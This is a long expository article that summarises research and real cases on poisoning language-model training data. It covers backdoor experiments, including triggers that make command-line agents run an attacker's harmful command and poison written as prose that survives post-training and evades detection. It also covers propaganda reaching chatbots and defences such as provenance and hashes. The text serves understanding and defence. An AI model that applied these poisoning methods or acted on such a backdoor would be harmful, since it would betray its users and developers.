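In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on more data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models of four sizes on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest on half and on twice that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

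The backdoor was again gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text was visibly degraded.

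With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison rate was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260\text{ billion}}=\frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}}\approx 0.00016\%$$

The table compares this with what an attacker would need if the requirement were 0.1% of tokens.

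| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

In the largest model, 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well, though matching the smallest model's poison rate would have required about 5,400. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had processed roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

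Larger models learn more from each example, so their size might have made up for the dilution of the poison. The runs with half and double the usual data test this by varying the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size, and the variation made little difference. But fourfold is much smaller than the twentyfold difference between the smallest and largest models, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that model size may have helped offset the dilution.

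The researchers also tested a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they took a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on mixtures with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model was trained on.

The arrangement of the poisoned samples had some effect. Training processes examples in batches and updates the model's parameters once per batch. When the researchers packed many poisoned samples into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect this is because learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates. An attacker whose documents are scattered through a huge collection gets those separate updates without having to arrange them.

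### Why clean text doesn't dilute a trigger

The spam filter with an extra input for an odd phrase suggests an explanation. Ordinary messages never changed that input's weight, and a million more would not have changed it either. The separation is less complete in a language model, because clean text changes parameters that the backdoor also uses. But clean text without the trigger contains no evidence about what should follow the trigger.

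Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but their fine-tuning experiments fit it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, so that it complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refused them otherwise. Raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned samples this took. With $n$ examples in total and $k$ of them poisoned, a curve fitted to the results was

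$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The poison rate falls from 3% to 0.034%, and the attacker writes four more samples. (Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide outside the range they tested.)

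The extra clean examples in this experiment were harmless requests, which have little to do with the backdoor. The number of harmful requests that the model learned to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned samples. Clean data related to the unwanted behaviour weakens a backdoor much more. After planting the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the researchers trained the model on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these were enough to cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%.

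The number of poisoned samples needed for an attack is constant only while the training settings stay the same. One of these settings is the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples, it took 90 poisoned samples to reach a success rate of 80% at the lowest learning rate, and 20 at a rate 16 times higher.

### What happens between the poisoned documents

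Backdoors fade when a model continues training on clean data alone. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the German backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 updates on clean data. The rate depended on how the researchers had arranged the poison, but they had only three cases and found no clear pattern. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

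The result may not hold for much larger training sets, where the same number of poisoned documents would be farther apart. With 250 documents spread at random, the smallest model's training data had one about every 48 million tokens, and the largest model's had one about every billion. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the average gap would be 40 billion tokens. If the gap is large enough, a model might forget more between two poisoned documents than it learns from each. The experiments show no sign of this at 13 billion parameters, but they don't rule it out at larger scales.

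Souly and colleagues also caution that writing gibberish and changing language are simple behaviours, and that more complicated ones may need more poison. They acknowledge that they did not show their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. When they gave the 6.9-billion-parameter model a small imitation of safety training, aimed at the German answers, the backdoor almost disappeared.

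### An agent that runs the attacker's command

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They built command-line agents, language models that carry out a user's request by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command chosen by the attacker. They also put their models through full post-training on clean data.

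The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each was pretrained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% were poisoned, or 100 million tokens in about 500,000 short documents. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks that a computer can check.

One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a type of file path that occurs naturally on one particular company's computers. The researchers tried each of about 1,000 requests 32 times. The table shows how often the agent produced the harmful command after all the post-training, both as the share of requests on which it did so at least once and as the share of individual tries.

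| Parameters | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Planted trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Planted trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Models trained without poison never produced the command. Poisoned models produced it on at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent, and scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

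Counting any success in 32 tries makes more sense for an agent that encounters the trigger every day than for one that encounters it once. The planted trigger also worked unevenly across requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of setting it off on each try, about 44% of requests would have done so at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so a small group of requests must account for most of the successes.

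Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different requests, so the natural one was probably not nine times as effective as the planted one. Requests with the natural trigger asked for help setting up software, where a command like the attacker's is a plausible answer. Requests with the planted trigger asked for unrelated jobs, and the researchers had removed any that might have called for a similar command.

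Post-training made the backdoor more effective. After pretraining alone, the 4-billion-parameter models responded to the natural trigger on an average of 30% of requests, with individual models ranging from 1% to 85%. They had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Supervised fine-tuning taught them the format and raised the average to 92%, which later stages hardly changed.

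Success rose with model size for both triggers. Since all three sizes trained on the same amounts of clean text and poison, this supports the idea that larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples. It doesn't help determine whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters, for the same reason as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Success also varied widely between repetitions, ranging from 24% to 84% across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger.

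### Stating the rule or showing it

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were example dialogues, a format Zhang and colleagues had also used, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command as if it were a technical fact, in prose like that of a manual or a forum answer. The figures in the table are for the prose documents.

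Dialogues worked far less well than prose, even though they seem like a more direct way to teach the model. In the largest model, the natural trigger succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests with prose, but on only 3.2% with dialogues. The planted trigger's success rate fell from 10.5% with prose to zero with dialogues.

According to the researchers, dialogues teach a habit of reply, while the prose teaches something closer to a belief about what a situation requires. Post-training consists largely of teaching new habits of reply. Clean post-training shows the model how to use commands but never contradicts the false fact, so the model can still act on it. After supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor carried over to new cases as a general rule would, working on 92.0% of requests with file paths that had never appeared in the poison and 92.2% of those with paths that had.

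Nobody has measured the supposed belief directly. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the prose came in 50 styles and the dialogues in 20. Some of the prose's advantage may therefore come from variety, since a model trained on the same connection in many settings may be less likely to tie it to any one of them. Separating the two effects would require writing both kinds of poison in the same number of styles.

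Poison written as prose is also harder for developers to find than text laid out as a chat, which is easy to search for, because a paragraph from a false manual looks like millions of genuine ones.

### Documents or tokens?

Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts of poison in the 4-billion-parameter model, using the prose and the planted trigger. They tested each amount only once.

| Share of tokens | Poisoned documents | At least once in 32 tries | Single try |
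|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the backdoor still worked, but the agent ran the command on only about one try in 1,400. The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is about six requests in a thousand, so it doesn't mean that less poison worked better.

A rate of 0.0005% is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. About the same amount of text reliably planted a gibberish backdoor but only a faint version of this one. Hu and colleagues also tried using just 250 documents, in five runs covering all three sizes, and the attack never worked.

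These failures are consistent with the earlier result. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged only 200 tokens, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. The behaviour was also harder to learn and had to survive more training. But the failures do show that 250 documents is not a general threshold, only an amount that worked for one simple behaviour with long documents. Neither team varied document length separately from the number of documents.

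The earlier estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages to get 250 comments into a training set treats a 37-word comment as equal to a 1,680-token document. If the number of tokens matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 such comments to supply 420,000 tokens, which would take around 6.5 million attempts.

In another run, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, and the planted trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 20.8% of requests. In the main experiment, three models of that size got ten times as many poisoned documents and a poison rate four times as high, but the trigger worked on no more than 9.4% of requests in any of them. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their percentage explains this result. Differences between runs can evidently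 matter more than a tenfold difference in the number of poisoned documents, at least for a weak backdoor like this one.

### Preferences that faded

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often web comments reach training data, also tested how such comments affect a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor, with no trigger. For each pair of companies, they wrote 40 of these for training, repeated them as often as the poison rate required, and kept 20 others for testing.

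The test compared two sentences that were identical except that the companies' names were swapped. The researchers recorded how often the model gave a higher probability to the sentence that favoured the attacker's company. Clean models did so a little over half the time. Poisoning 0.1% of tokens raised the rate by 19 to 21 percentage points in base models, which have had no post-training.

Graf and colleagues report the poison as a percentage, but multiplying it by the size of each training set gives the number of poisoned tokens. The table lists eight of their fifteen base models in order of that number.

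| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Parameters | Share of tokens | Shift towards the attacker's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 points |
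| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

The size of the shift correlates much more closely with the number of poisoned tokens than with their percentage of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model with 260,000 poisoned tokens and the 709-million-parameter model with 284,000 shifted by similar amounts, although their poison rates differed by a factor of ten. Above a few million poisoned tokens, the effect levelled off at around 20 points. Model size varied along with everything else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token count, but it extends the finding about counts to an attack without a trigger. The result also fits the explanation from clean text, since few ordinary pages compare these companies.

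Most of the effect disappeared after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model, from 20.7 to 0.9 in the 709-million-parameter model, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. In the largest model, a hundredfold difference in the poison rate no longer mattered, because the shift was 2 to 3 points at every rate.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the backdoors survived post-training and were strongest in the largest model. One likely reason they survived is that fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, such as one about two companies, but seldom affects a response that appears only after a trigger.

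That can't be the whole explanation, because the product preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted had no trigger either, and they survived fine-tuning in models of similar size and larger. The amount of poison also doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens for 100 comparisons, apparently about a million for each. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on up to 52 million for a single comparison, and its preference still faded.

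The two teams fine-tuned their models on different data, and more thorough fine-tuning would presumably erase more of the poison's effect. Part of the drop may also come from the testing method. Graf and colleagues questioned each base model in the same format as its poison, but the fine-tuned models in a chat format that the poison had never used. The most useful experiment would put the same set of poisoned models through each team's post-training and test them all the same way.

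The form of the poison might also matter. Forty answers repeated thousands of times could teach a model those answers without giving it a general opinion, whereas Hu and colleagues' false fact appeared in half a million different documents. Graf and colleagues removed the labels that marked their text as a dialogue. This made almost no difference in base models, but after fine-tuning, the two largest models showed no effect from the unlabelled text. That text was still a question followed by an answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the effect of prose that states a preference as fact would last longer.

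### Damage to the model as a whole

All these attacks aim at particular answers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison lowers a model's quality on ordinary text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing gibberish or sudden changes of language, and compared each with a clean model of the same design. For a poison rate $\varepsilon$, measured in tokens, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

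$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ measures how fast the damage grows with the amount of poison. Ten times the poison does ten times the damage if $a$ is 1, and a hundred times the damage if $a$ is 2.

A simple argument suggests that $a$ should be 2. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and its loss on clean data is $\frac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta_0$. Poison adds a constant pull $\varepsilon g$ in one direction. The best value for the mixture is then $\varepsilon g/h$ away from $\theta_0$, and the clean loss there has risen by

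$$\frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon g}{h}\right)^2=\frac{g^2}{2h}\,\varepsilon^2$$

A smooth loss is flat at its minimum, so a small change in the parameters raises it very little. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds for models with many parameters, as long as the loss is smooth and training reaches the minimum.

The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed during training and with the size of the model. Their explanation is that training stops before it reaches the bottom. A model quickly learns whatever changes its loss steeply and is slow to learn along directions where the loss is nearly flat. Poison has most leverage in those flat directions, because little resists it there. If the unfinished clean learning shrinks with training time $T$ as $T^{-\beta}$ and the influence of the poison grows as $T^{\gamma}$, the two balance at a point where

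$$a=\frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

For example, with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, $a$ is 4/3, and ten times the poison does about 22 times the damage. The formula applies only if training stops near the point of balance, which Halder and colleagues assume. They say the link between their theory and real language models has not yet been established.

They could solve exactly a simpler model in which each training example affects only one of many parameters. The chance of a value above $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. The exponent $a$ is $2-2/q$ when data are plentiful for each parameter and $q/(q+2)$ when they are scarce. For $q=2$ these are 1 and 1/2, so a hundredth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage when data are plentiful and a tenth when they are scarce. The results differ because plentiful clean examples outnumber the poison on every parameter, whereas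 with scarce data a single poisoned example can land where there are only a few clean ones and overwhelm them.

A trigger is like an extreme case of scarcity, because no clean examples involve it. On ordinary text, clean examples compete with the poison, so the percentage of the training set that is poisoned matters. If an attacker's contribution stays fixed while the training set grows tenfold, $\varepsilon$ falls to a tenth, and with $a=4/3$ the general damage falls to about 1/22 of its previous level. A developer who checks only how well the model predicts clean text would see the poison apparently become harmless as the dataset grew, even if the trigger still worked.

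## Has data poisoning happened outside the laboratory?

People have tried to poison models that the public uses, but no public case seems to prove a complete attack. Proof would require evidence that someone meant to corrupt a model, that their material entered its training data, and that the model changed as a result. The table lists the cases with the most complete evidence first.

| Case | Did somebody mean to corrupt a model? | Did the material enter training data? | Did a model change as a result? |
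|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state media in web text | No evidence of it | Yes | Yes in an experiment, and probably in commercial models |
| False "not spam" reports to Gmail (2017–18) | Yes | Probably | Not disclosed |
| Abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay (2016) | Yes | Disputed | Its posts did, but perhaps not through training |
| Invented stories on Reddit (2026) | Yes | Unknown | A search summary repeated one, probably without training on it |
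| Nightshade, a tool for artists (2023) | Yes, in self-defence | Unknown | Only in the researchers' tests |
| Poison Fountain, a sabotage campaign (2026) | Yes | Unknown | Not shown |
| The Pravda network of pro-Russian websites (since 2022) | Probably | Some pages are in public web archives | Not shown |

### Influence without an attack

The first case is probably not poisoning, because the Chinese government controls its media to influence people. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, compared an open collection of web text called CulturaX with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

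Researchers further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on text from Chinese state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, so they had presumably trained on some of this text. Nine annotators compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of comparisons.

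The comparison between languages doesn't prove that state media caused the difference, since Chinese and English writing about China also differ in other ways. But together with the Llama experiment, it is good evidence that governments already influence these models. Waight and colleagues warn that this gives governments a reason to influence them deliberately.

### Spam reported as "not spam"

Gmail users can mark a message in their spam folder as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes in *Attacks against machine learning* how some of the most advanced spammer groups exploited this by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Each false report flipped a message's label and was meant to shift the filter's boundary in the spammers' favour.

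Bursztein doesn't say whether the attempts changed the filter. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so spammers who skewed one part would still have had to get past the rest. Google ran the filter, so it was well placed to see the attempts, but it had little reason to publicize any that worked.

His examples of poisoning also include a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. Those ratings could have lowered the app's ranking even if no model was trained on them.

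### What did Tay learn?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), where its vice-president Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay.

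Lee didn't explain the vulnerability. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay both parroted a phrase and added it to its vocabulary when users told it to "repeat after me". Users poisoned Tay in the strict sense only if its parameters changed during those 16 hours. If Tay only parroted phrases, it learned nothing, and if it stored and reused them, users had only planted text in its memory.

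The evidence that Tay learned comes mostly from Microsoft's own descriptions. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. In a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), Lee wrote that Microsoft had expected "to learn more and for the AI to get better and better" through contact with users. Neither statement specifies how quickly Tay was supposed to learn, or whether engineers would first choose what it learned from. However, Tay gave several people almost identical replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, which made some observers suspect that Microsoft had written those replies by hand. Users therefore probably didn't teach Tay everything it said, but this doesn't show where the offensive posts came from.

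### Artists who poison their own pictures

Some people poison data openly, as self-defence or protest. *Nightshade* (2023) describes a tool for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work without permission. Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Nightshade uses the feature collision from the "poison frogs" attack to give a picture captioned "dog" the features of, say, a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

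In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, depicted one subject. So few were enough because, as with the face-recognition backdoors, the poisoned images compete mainly with unpoisoned images of the same subject. The damage also spread to related subjects.

The researchers hoped the threat would push developers to negotiate licences for the pictures they train on. *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025) reports that Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, had together been downloaded more than 8.8 million times by June 2025. Downloads don't show how many altered pictures are online or how many a developer has trained on, and no developer seems to have reported a model damaged by them.

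*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns from public examples what the alterations look like, finds them in new pictures and removes them. It detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, where some of the work took place. The researchers published it to warn artists that they were still at risk. Detection alone wouldn't defeat an artist's purpose, because a developer who discards an altered picture has done what the artist wanted. The artist loses only if the developer removes the alterations and trains on the picture.

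### Sabotage as protest

Poison Fountain, a campaign that started in January 2026, has a broader aim. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the campaigners call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and want to damage it. They argue that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world. They ask website owners to put hidden links in their pages that lead crawlers to poisoned data, which consists of computer code with bugs and logical errors. One of the campaigners told *The Register*, a technology news site, that members of the group work for large US AI companies.

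Landymore points out that nobody knows how many site owners will join in or how easily developers will filter out the faulty code. The campaign also aims to make models worse in general, and Halder and colleagues' theory predicts that dilution weakens this kind of attack.

In June 2026, members of a Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after Vice President JD Vance bit him. For a while, people who asked DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead read in its AI search summary that he had "died, June 7, 2026, from rabies". AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) put the community's following at 46,000. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the posts were clearly satire.

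This was probably not data poisoning in the strict sense. A search summary is based on the pages the search finds, so the model could repeat the story without having trained on it. DuckDuckGo also told NPR, the US public radio network, that it fixes flagged answers "continuously", which it could hardly do if every fix meant retraining a model. The posts may still end up in a later model's training data, but nobody has shown that they have.

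### Harm to bystanders

In TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, Eric Hal Schwartz warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Buggy code from a poisoned model harms the programmer who accepts it, and the people who use the programmer's software, before it harms the company that trained the model. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab argues in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that smaller developers and makers of open models rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it rigorously. If the large companies that protesters target remove the poison, it could therefore still damage a free model that a university or a charity uses.

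Nightshade is easier to defend than an invented news story because it affects only pictures that an artist chooses to alter, and a developer can avoid the poison by not using them. An invented story misleads anybody who comes across it, whether or not AI is involved.

### Millions of pages that nobody reads

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It has very few readers, and one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models instead of people, and called this "LLM grooming".

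The lack of readers is reasonable evidence of intent, though a site like this might also exist to influence search rankings or to impress whoever pays for it. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". However, TigerWeb, a company in Crimea, administers the network, so Dougan's speech doesn't establish what TigerWeb intends.

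The best-known evidence of an effect comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

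Those links suggest the chatbots had found the articles by searching the web. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit, and developers take much longer than that to train and release a model. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", although its references to infected models made this easy to miss.

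Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed data voids as another explanation. A data void is a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search turns up mostly unreliable ones. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeated them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. Nearly all of those references came in answers to very specific questions, such as questions about details of alleged biological laboratories that only Pravda sites had reported. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing the full set.

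Their study has its own limits. They used only 13 prompts, though they repeated them many times, and Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. They also reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions, but a model trained on Pravda articles could repeat the articles' claims without linking to anything. A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing a story that no reliable source has covered. That would be deliberate manipulation of a chatbot, even though it wouldn't involve training.

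Three audits from 2026 help explain why the numbers differ so much. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro generated questions automatically from propaganda and from ordinary news. They summarise the results in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). NPR worked with NewsGuard on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which also covered false claims from China and Iran. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index looked for topics with little mainstream coverage.

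| Audit | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims, with a third of prompts written to produce misinformation | 34% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts based on false claims | 5% supported the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions, with nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives, even on questions about those narratives |
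| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | 30 questions about 15 recent false claims | About a quarter failed to debunk the claim fully |
| GDI, 2026 | Questions on topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated a contested or false claim |

The models and scoring rules varied too, but the choice of questions seems to matter most. Chatbots seldom repeat propaganda when asked an ordinary question about Ukraine, but they often do when asked about a story that only propagandists have covered. This fits the data-void explanation well. It doesn't rule out poisoned training data, because most of the chatbots could search the web, and you can't tell from an answer alone whether a claim came from a search or from the model's parameters.

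### Looking for Pravda in the training data

DFRLab found that Common Crawl's web archive held 37 articles from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each of the archive's regular releases contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up only about 0.002% of it.

DFRLab tested whether models had learned such material by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model without post-training, the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. The test couldn't work for Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. But the model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that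 year.

This shows that Russian propaganda has reached a major model's training data, but not that RT was trying to poison AI or that the article changed how the model answers questions. Another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta, which made the model, may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models memorise mainly text that they see many times.

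DFRLab considers it almost certain that the Pravda pages will skew future models, and cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. That comparison is weak because the backdoor depended on a trigger that no honest text contained, while most of what Pravda publishes about Ukraine competes with a great deal of accurate reporting. The risk is greater for invented stories and for languages with less text online.

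Brandizzi reports in *The Digital Poisoners* that the pages have already reached Nemotron, a filtered training set from the chip maker Nvidia. He searched it for 306 web domains linked to the network and found 28,918 documents from them. But the same search found matching pages in Common Crawl from 2013, nine years before the network began. About two thirds of the Common Crawl matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, so the search may have picked up two ordinary newspapers, *Ukrainska Pravda* and the Slovak *Pravda*. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the Common Crawl matches as hard propaganda.

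### Why are there so few confirmed cases?

Attackers may have easier methods. A false page can affect a chatbot's answers as soon as a search finds it, whereas poisoned training data may take months to have an effect, or never have one. Alyukov and colleagues note that hostile groups mostly use AI for everyday jobs such as adapting malware, writing phishing messages and translating. If this explains the shortage, investigators should find a lot of manipulation in search results and little in training sets. False claims should also disappear from a chatbot's answers when its web search is off. The Reddit story and most of the Pravda evidence fit this pattern, and auditors could easily test this explanation by asking every question with and without search.

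Another possibility is that developers filter their data well. If so, raw web archives should contain plenty of poison, filtered collections should contain little, and models from less careful developers should show more damage. The failure to reproduce Doppelgänger's pages fits this explanation, and Meta told NPR that it filters its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes a filter that removes websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. But the model's developers knew of no earlier language model whose makers had filtered out Russian state propaganda this way. General quality filters also let through well-written propaganda, such as the RT article that Llama could recite.

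Another possible explanation is that successful poisoning goes unnoticed. Most of the known attackers were easy to notice because they sent spam reports in bulk, published millions of articles or announced what they were doing. Somebody planting a backdoor would avoid doing any of these things. If so, cases will come to light late, through a leak, a confession or an attack that goes wrong, and investigators with access to both a model and its training data will find poison that ordinary users missed.

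It is also the hardest explanation to disprove, since a lack of confirmed cases fits all three equally well. Researchers can look for evidence in the few models whose developers publish all their training data. If they searched several of those thoroughly and found nothing, hidden poisoning would become less plausible, at least for open models, but only the developers can search most commercial models this way.

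## How can poisoning be prevented, found and undone?

Usually only a model's developers can see everything it trained on, so most of the defence is up to them. They can check the data before training, train in a way that limits what a few bad examples can do, or examine the finished model.

### Records and hashes

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have changed it. For each review, the online shop could store the account that posted it, the date, the order number and the models later trained on it. This wouldn't prevent false reviews, but if the shop found out in September that one account had been lying since March, it could remove all of that account's reviews and see which models needed retraining. Without the record, it would have to judge two million reviews one at a time.

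A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to resist deliberate tampering. It is a short number, often 256 bits long, computed from a file of any size. Finding a second file that matches a given hash should be infeasible, so comparing a downloaded picture's hash with the published one reveals whether somebody has swapped the picture on an expired domain.

A hash can't show whether a file was already poisoned when the hash was computed. The check also fails if an attacker can replace both the file and its published hash, so developers need to store the hash separately or sign it. A digital signature shows who vouched for a file, but that person may have been deceived or bribed.

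Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that downloaded models need the same checks. The report covers a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, launched in 2019. It also warns that no single organisation can realistically vet all the outside data and models it uses.

### Limits on contributors

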